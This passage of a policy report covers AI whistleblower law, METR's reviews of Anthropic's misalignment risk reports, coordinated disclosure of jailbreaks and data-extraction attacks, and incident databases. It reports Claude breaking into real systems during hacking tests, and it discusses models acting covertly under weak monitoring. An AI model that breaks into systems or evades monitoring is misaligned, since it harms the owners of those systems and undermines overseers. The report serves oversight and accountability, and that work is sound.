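California's SB 53 now bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the authorities. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, noted that the law does not specifically address companies that take back a departing employee's shares. A developer that cancelled someone's shares for going to the attorney general would probably be breaking the law's ban on retaliation. The law offers much less protection to a former employee who criticises the company in public, as Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

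### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature gave the strongest protection to a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A court may have to decide who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading would include anyone working on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team.

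A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" it but doesn't have to be right. The danger must still meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expects 40 deaths has no protection under this rule. Nor does an engineer who fears that a person will direct a model to carry out a huge cyberattack, because the law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

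The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. OES receives the companies' own incident reports, but the employee cannot report a danger to it if the danger breaks no law.

Developers above SB 53's revenue threshold must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who filed a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with directors and officers every quarter, except any director or officer accused in the report. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The law doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who filed a report.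 An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

An employee who sues must first show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because companies rarely record that they are firing someone for speaking up. Judges can also order temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from speaking up.

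The financial penalties are weaker. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages. Employers' lawyers seem to take the threat of lawsuits more seriously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* warns companies to expect claims for damages and legal fees, and advises them to review any action they take against covered employees.

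It is also unclear what officials would do with a report, and an employee who follows SB 53 may not reach anyone with the power to stop a release. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

### How the protection shrank

Early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened had similarly recommended in June 2025 that all employees, contractors and third parties be protected. An analysis for the California Legislature described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

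Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, limited the new protection to employees in safety roles and raised the threshold for what they could report. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Senator Scott Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener said he could not recall the details. His office would not name the people involved, but it acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the law. These accounts do not establish who asked for the narrower definition.

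Wiener called the result "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports, whether they come from employees or contractors.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a foreseeable catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, contrary to what the Public Press states. However, it may be difficult for an employee to have good enough grounds to believe that the harm would pass the threshold.

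### Three people who see the same danger

Suppose a large California developer is a week from releasing a model. Internal tests show that it can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and managers have weakened the filter that blocked such answers because customers complained. Three people find out and reasonably believe that hundreds could die.

The first, a safety evaluator who ran the tests, is almost certainly a covered employee. She can go to the attorney general before the release. If the company fires her for it, she can sue, and the company would bear most of the burden of proof.

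The second is a contractor the developer hired for six months to attack the model's safeguards. He may understand the danger better than anyone, but SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect only employees. If he works full-time for the developer, he could argue in court that he is effectively an employee, but by then he would have lost the contract.

The third is a sales engineer, who noticed the weakened filter while preparing a demonstration and then read the test results. He is an employee, but managing catastrophic risk is not his job, so he has no protection for reporting the danger itself. California's general whistleblower law does protect him if he reasonably believes that the company broke a law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so he could report the weakened filter if the framework promised to keep it, but he may have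 nothing to report if the framework is vague.

This route is one of SB 53's better features. Before the law, a misleading statement about a safety framework was not clearly illegal, and now any employee can report one to the authorities. But the route makes most employees' protection depend partly on how carefully their employer drafted its promises.

### New York, Europe and the federal bill

All three would be better protected under New York law. The state's RAISE Act relies on an existing whistleblower statute that covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That statute also protects contractors, and a report of a serious threat to one person can qualify.

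The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers even more people, including contractors, trainees, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. Covering relatives matters because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, both spouses often work in AI in the San Francisco area. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

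But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, not of dangers in general. Since August 2026 those breaches have included violations of the AI Act. Reports of danger can still qualify, because the act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that knowingly weakened the filter in the nerve-agent example might well be in breach.

In November 2025, the AI Office opened a tool that lets people anonymously report suspected violations by developers of general-purpose models and receive replies from officials. The protection of the EU's whistleblower directive did not extend to the AI Act until nine months later. Employees in San Francisco can also use the tool, but they would probably have to rely on American law if their company found out and fired them.

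Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025. The bill would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

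The bill has support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, but it was still in that committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Their amendment, which also covers contractors, was still only a proposal in August.

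| | California | New York | EU directive | Proposed federal amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected | Protected | If reporting a breach of the AI Act | Protected |
| Contractor | Probably not | Protected | If reporting a breach of the AI Act | Protected |
| Sales engineer | Only if reporting a breach of the law | Protected | If reporting a breach of the AI Act | Protected |

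### How employees have spoken up so far

The number of reports made under SB 53 is not yet public. The attorney general must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year, starting on January 1, 2027. Until then, the evidence comes mostly from people who went public or lost their jobs, so it leaves out employees who reported a problem quietly and saw the company fix it.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she raised. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases discourage remaining staff from raising concerns, because almost no one could prove that a firing was retaliation.

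A second dispute at OpenAI, over three safety researchers, became public on October 1. The company told CBS News that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three published a letter disputing this.

Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public post in which he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, and said that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said that she had accidentally opened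 an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details that would let anyone check. Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not help them much. The law does not protect employees for what they tell METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI. The researchers would have a stronger case if they had raised the same dangers with their managers and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

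Going public can bring faster results. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could escape human control. Within days, members of Congress were calling for new rules (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). The New York City Council then invited him to testify while it considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). SB 53 does not protect public warnings like his, but his reached more lawmakers than a confidential report to the attorney general would have.

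### The companies' concerns

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Gandhi, who supported SB 53, told the Public Press that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly. An employee with a grievance could disclose technical details that a rival would want and call the disclosure a safety report.

SB 53 already partly addresses the risk that reports will leak trade secrets. Reports go to officials or stay inside the company and, like incident reports, are exempt from California's public records law. The risk of a leak also depends more on who receives a report than on who writes it. A contractor's confidential report to the attorney general need not reveal more than an evaluator's, so protecting trade secrets is a better reason to restrict who receives reports than to exclude contractors.

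Security is a more serious concern. An employee's report might describe a working jailbreak or explain how to access a model's weights, and an official's inbox could be easier to break into than the developer's systems. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirements for the external channels, which is bad for both the employee and the company. Secure channels and staff trained to handle such material would help both.

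Employees can also be wrong. An evaluator may see an alarming result without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem. A mistaken report could delay a useful product or damage the company's reputation. The requirement for reasonable cause screens out some false alarms, and a good internal channel would catch others, because the company could explain the fix in its monthly update. But employees will use that channel only if they trust it. The three researchers wrote that they feared their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

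## Outside testers, security researchers and scientific panels

Outside experts can criticise an AI company without risking a job there, but most can examine only what the company lets them see. Some review a company's models under an agreement with it. Others find flaws in public products without being asked, which may break the company's terms of service. Governments also appoint scientific panels to assess the evidence that these experts and the companies produce.

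### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face intrusion, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably stop most misaligned behaviour before it led to a catastrophe. The argument covers models that existed on July 15, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

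In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. However, they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

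An official who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the warning. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, there is less reason to expect each more capable model to be safe. Anthropic was already selling a newer model by the autumn.

METR's researchers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples in that version, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't examine the examples behind this view.

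Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company and wrote that none of their conclusions changed.

METR had more access in its first review, a year earlier. It received an unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). An evaluator's access can shrink from one review to the next, even at the same company, because each agreement sets new terms.

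Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly on the basis of an internal survey about how people used them. In May 2026, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk (METR, 2026). METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

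### Access, contracts and the right to publish

Anthropic changed the terms on October 15, too late for the review published five days later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can make them remove some sensitive findings.

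METR published two results of this closer access on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

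METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but warned that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to judge whether METR or Anthropic is right.

The October review was subject to a veto, but nothing was cut from it. The November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redaction even though there was no veto, largely because METR had seen far more material that Anthropic considered secret. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence. Better measures are whether the evaluator chooses its own questions, can reveal that the company made cuts, and can publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

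Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She says developers learn about one another's safety methods mostly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are difficult. She adds that publishing the evidence would let scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company employees do from moving fast, join the debate. It would also let readers judge the evaluators, because a verdict alone doesn't show whether an investigation was careful or just friendly to the developer.

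Publishing details of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help a less careful company do the same, so the redactions may serve safety as well as Anthropic's commercial interests. A regulator with the legal power to read the redacted passages in confidence could check whether they were justified, but METR's agreement gives no regulator that role.

Some critics think METR is the wrong organisation to rely on. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw if they applied to it. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

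METR's reviews, which have repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, are better evidence of its independence than its location is. But the concern about access is hard to answer, because METR must preserve its relationship with the company it assesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

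Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who can work only on Anthropic's equipment depend on the company in one sense, and more independent funding would not change that.

Preparing records for an outside reviewer can reveal problems before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it discovered a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

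An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents that companies use internally. A government could not get that comparison from any one company's risk report, but repeating it depends on each company agreeing to take part.

### How coordinated disclosure works

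Most security researchers have no agreement with the company whose product they study. Coordinated disclosure gives them a way to warn it without also warning attackers. For ordinary software, it usually goes like this:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw and writes down how to reproduce it, using no more of other people's data than necessary.
2. She reports it privately to the company, through a security address or a web form.
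3. The company reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and says when it expects to have a fix.
4. They agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally allows 90 days.
5. The company releases the fix, and users install it.
6. The researcher publishes her findings, and the company usually credits her.

If a company ignores a researcher who reports a flaw, she can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to step in. A deadline for public disclosure matters because without one the company could keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

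AI researchers have also reported flaws to companies before publishing them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August 2023, waited 90 days and then published. They also shared their findings with the makers of other models they had studied.

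### Why AI flaws are harder to fix

The ChatGPT case also shows where AI doesn't fit the procedure. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model would still have memorised the data, and another request might extract it. Nasr and colleagues therefore distinguished the exploit, which a company can block quickly, from the underlying vulnerability, which may require training the model differently.

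Many AI models share weaknesses. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for strings of text that made openly available models answer harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models from other companies. The researchers warned several leading developers before publishing. Blocking the published strings did not solve the problem, because anyone with the method could generate new ones.

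This complicates the second and fifth steps. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one model may need to warn a dozen developers, including competitors of the company whose model she tested, and she can't reach everyone who has downloaded an open model. There isn't always a fix, so the attack may still work if she publishes after 90 days. But waiting for a complete repair may mean she never publishes, and customers will go on trusting a safeguard that she knows is weak.

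Even confirming a flaw can be difficult, because a model may give a dangerous answer once and refuse the next ten times, and an update may accidentally remove a jailbreak or bring it back. A useful report therefore states which version the researcher tested, how many attempts she made and how often they succeeded. She should also try the attack on other models if their terms allow it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for such reports and a coordination centre that would send each one to every developer it might affect. Under a CNAS plan, CAISI and the NSA would do part of the centre's work in the United States by testing reported jailbreaks on several companies' models.

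### Restricting the details of a biological flaw

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full even after a fix. Microsoft researchers faced this problem when they found that AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. They kept the finding confidential but told people who could act on it, including makers of the screening software, DNA manufacturers, biosecurity specialists and US officials. The group then spent about ten months testing and distributing improvements to the software.

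Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in the journal *Science* only afterwards, in October 2025. They left out the most sensitive data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds this material and decides who may see it. Applicants must say who they are and why they need it, and specialists review each request.

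Other scientists can therefore still check the work, and Microsoft does not decide who gets access. The same arrangement might suit a jailbreak that gives reliable help with a biological weapon. It would work poorly for most jailbreaks, because many models stay at the frontier for less than ten months, and if one person finds a simple trick, others will probably find it before then.

### Terms of service and the case for a safe harbour

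AI companies commonly ban attempts to get around their models' safeguards, so anyone testing those safeguards usually has to break the terms of service. Few of those terms distinguish researchers from criminals. In December 2023, soon after Nasr and colleagues published their attack, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning users that asking it to repeat a word forever might violate its terms.

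The penalty outside testers are most likely to face is having their account closed. The AI image company Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its model reproduced scenes from films. Losing an account partway through a study can end the work, even if the company never sues.

Outside testers face legal risks that are hard to estimate. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to use the main federal anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or dangerous medical advice, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. In 2024 US copyright officials rejected a request for an exemption that would have protected some of this research, because they found that copyright law was not the main obstacle to it.

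*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes legal and technical protections for researchers who test AI models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers and not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal if they are suspended. The paper suggests that companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, so that a developer could not approve only friendly researchers.

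If companies guaranteed that researchers' accounts would stay open, an attacker could claim to be a researcher. A company that sees someone asking how to culture a virus can't tell the two apart from the request alone, and has good reason to block the account at once. Registering researchers in advance would help, but it would exclude people who find a flaw by chance. For them, a quick appeal and a promise not to sue would be more practical than guaranteed access.

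The EU's Code of Practice contains a limited safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most powerful models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for publishing what they find. The evaluators must not misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. Because each company chooses which evaluators get access, the safe harbour gives less protection to researchers who weren't invited.

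### Bug bounties and trusted access

Companies sometimes pay outsiders to attack their systems. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to break a new set of classifiers. Of the more than 300 people who took part, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The company learned where the classifiers failed before relying on them in a product, which is hard to do with a few hired testers.

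A company that runs a bug bounty decides what counts as a flaw. OpenAI's first public programme, in 2023, paid for ordinary security bugs and excluded jailbreaks. Two years later the company offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, but only to approved applicants who signed non-disclosure agreements. Keeping a working jailbreak of that kind secret is reasonable, but the agreement could also stop a researcher from telling the public that the safeguards had failed. A better contract would keep the technique secret and let the researcher disclose the failure.

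Trusted-access programmes, which give vetted security specialists models with fewer restrictions, depend even more on the company's goodwill. In August 2026 some researchers reportedly lost access to OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders. Researchers in that position would need to know why the company had removed them and be able to appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. A promise not to sue would not help them. Without an explanation and an independent appeal, a researcher who depends on a model for her work has a reason to be careful about criticising its maker.

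### The International AI Safety Report

Governments need separate findings to be assessed together, because any one of them may be wrong or out of date. Countries that met at the Bletchley summit in 2023 therefore commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and has final responsibility for its text. Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and non-profit groups, within a wider group of over 100 experts. The secretariat is split between UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

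Specialists check early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior scientists, reviewers from companies and civil society, and the report's advisory panel. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Countries and international organisations nominate the advisory panel's members, and the panel's published list of countries includes China but not the United States.

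Governments' nominees can give only technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio's writing team accepts it "where appropriate". By contrast, governments approve the summary of each major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later but lets them weaken the wording. Bengio's team can write more freely and finish sooner, but no government has committed itself to its findings, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

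The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models and leaves out some subjects the first edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright. It adds scenarios through 2030, based on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. It also finds that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management remains voluntary.

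The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen first. A shared account of the evidence can better inform that choice, particularly for countries without their own testing institute.

An annual report is too slow to warn anyone about a particular model. The 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates in late 2025 to fill the gap between the first and second editions. Such updates can include more recent evidence, but they still rely mostly on published research, while companies hold the newest evidence.

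### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel with wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

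The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, apart from military uses. Each year it must produce a summary that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do. The General Assembly scheduled the first summary for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026 and the next for a meeting in New York in 2027.

Bengio's team narrowed its scope partly to complement other assessments, including the UN's, and left broader questions such as human rights and fairness to them. The UN panel has the stronger claim to speak to the whole world, because countries with no frontier developer had a vote on its members. But the United States, where most frontier developers are based, opposed the appointments, and the panel cannot make companies hand over test results.

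### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel can start a process that leads to action against a particular model. The AI Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI developers, and the Commission sought 60 members in 2025. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the developer.

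Suppose a company trains a model with slightly less computing power than the act's threshold for systemic risk, and so does not assess it for such risk. Members of the panel then read several university studies showing that the model is as good at hacking as larger models, and they send an alert to the AI Office. The office tells the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also investigate the model and restrict it if it finds serious problems. The Commission could also designate the model as having systemic risk, which would bring it under the same duties as larger models.

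Under Article 90, the AI Office "may" use its powers after an alert, but it does not have to, and it has no deadline for deciding. The panel has no right of its own to inspect a model. It can ask the Commission to demand information it needs for its work from a developer, but it must first give good reasons, which may be difficult when the evidence is inside the company.

No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026, only four months after the power took effect. Article 90 does not require anyone to announce an alert, so the panel could have sent one in confidence. Publishing at least the annual number of alerts, and how many led to an investigation, would show whether the panel is using the power, without revealing which models are under suspicion.

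## Civil society groups that track harm from AI in use

Consumer groups, children's charities and digital-rights campaigners are often the first to notice harms from AI, which scientific panels can then assess. Few of these groups can see a company's models, logs or internal tests, so they work from complaints, publicly available products, news reports and court cases.

### How outsiders find harm

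Some groups collect complaints. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, takes reports of child sexual abuse imagery from the public and searches for it. In early 2026 it found that people had used the Grok app, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Complaints can prove that a harm exists but not how common it is, because many victims never complain.

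Other groups open ordinary accounts and test the product, sometimes posing as children. They can find a danger before it injures anyone. But they choose the questions, so their results don't show how often real users run into the danger. If a product's output is public, researchers can take a random sample and estimate the total number of harmful outputs.

Groups that compile news reports cover more kinds of harm, but only those that journalists have written about. Lawsuits are slow and usually begin after someone has been harmed, but a court can make a company hand over its internal documents.

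### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research, is the best-known early test by outsiders. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group. The study tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified a person's gender from a photo. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries.

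Each product was right at least 87% of the time overall, but all three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on any other group. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on lighter-skinned men, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
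|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft announced its improved version in June 2018, four months after the paper came out. By August, all three companies in the first test had lowered their error rates. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that test, had error rates similar to the three companies' original ones. This suggests that publicly naming companies prompted them to improve, though some might have done so anyway.

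Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version of its software and had tested how well it guessed gender, whereas police use it to match faces to identities. These are different tasks, and the audit could not show how often police would get a false match. Buolamwini replied that bias in one of a company's face products is a reason to doubt that its others are unbiased. Amazon suspended police use of its software in June 2020, about 17 months after the second audit appeared, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Critics had evidence from the audits, but Amazon probably acted when it did because of the protests.

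### How the public databases work

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit archive to which anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor checks that the article describes a specific event in which someone suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and that the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the article to the existing entry. Otherwise the editor creates a new entry with a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever it harmed. The entry records what sources allege, and the editors do not rule on whether the allegations are true.

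Entry numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 entries added in three months, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because it is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated news. They also write each entry's title and summary.

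In early October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards, but not all were separate harmful events. It listed a warning about AI by the head of the Japanese investor SoftBank as a hazard, and it had two entries, dated a day apart, for one deepfake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor.

### Why the counts follow the press

A harm must get through four stages to reach a database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and pass the record to someone who will report it. The losses compound, so if half of the remaining cases dropped out at each stage, the database would contain one in 16.

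Some harms are much more likely than others to be noticed. When an American chatbot produces something shocking, newspapers can report it widely within a day. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

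Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton says he noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. His search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but the count does not mean that Kosovo had a tenth of the world's AI incidents.

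Trends are just as hard to interpret. Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't prove that AI is getting safer, because more news about product launches and stock prices would also lower it.

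*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts a partial remedy from disease surveillance. It divides the number of incidents by a measure of how much people use the technology, corrects for late reports, and uses Google search trends to distinguish a real increase from a burst of public attention. These corrections can't recover cases that nobody reported. For now, the databases can supply examples of a harm but can't reliably measure how common it is. They also can't use the reports that developers must file with California, because those are confidential.

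### Grok's sexualised images

xAI released an image and video generator called Grok Imagine on August 4, 2025. Its "spicy" mode could produce nudity. Ten days later, 15 groups wrote to state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025) describes what they had found by testing it. The app did not offer spicy mode for uploaded photos of real people, but it would make nude videos from AI images that looked like them. The groups warned that xAI could drop the limit on real photos at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

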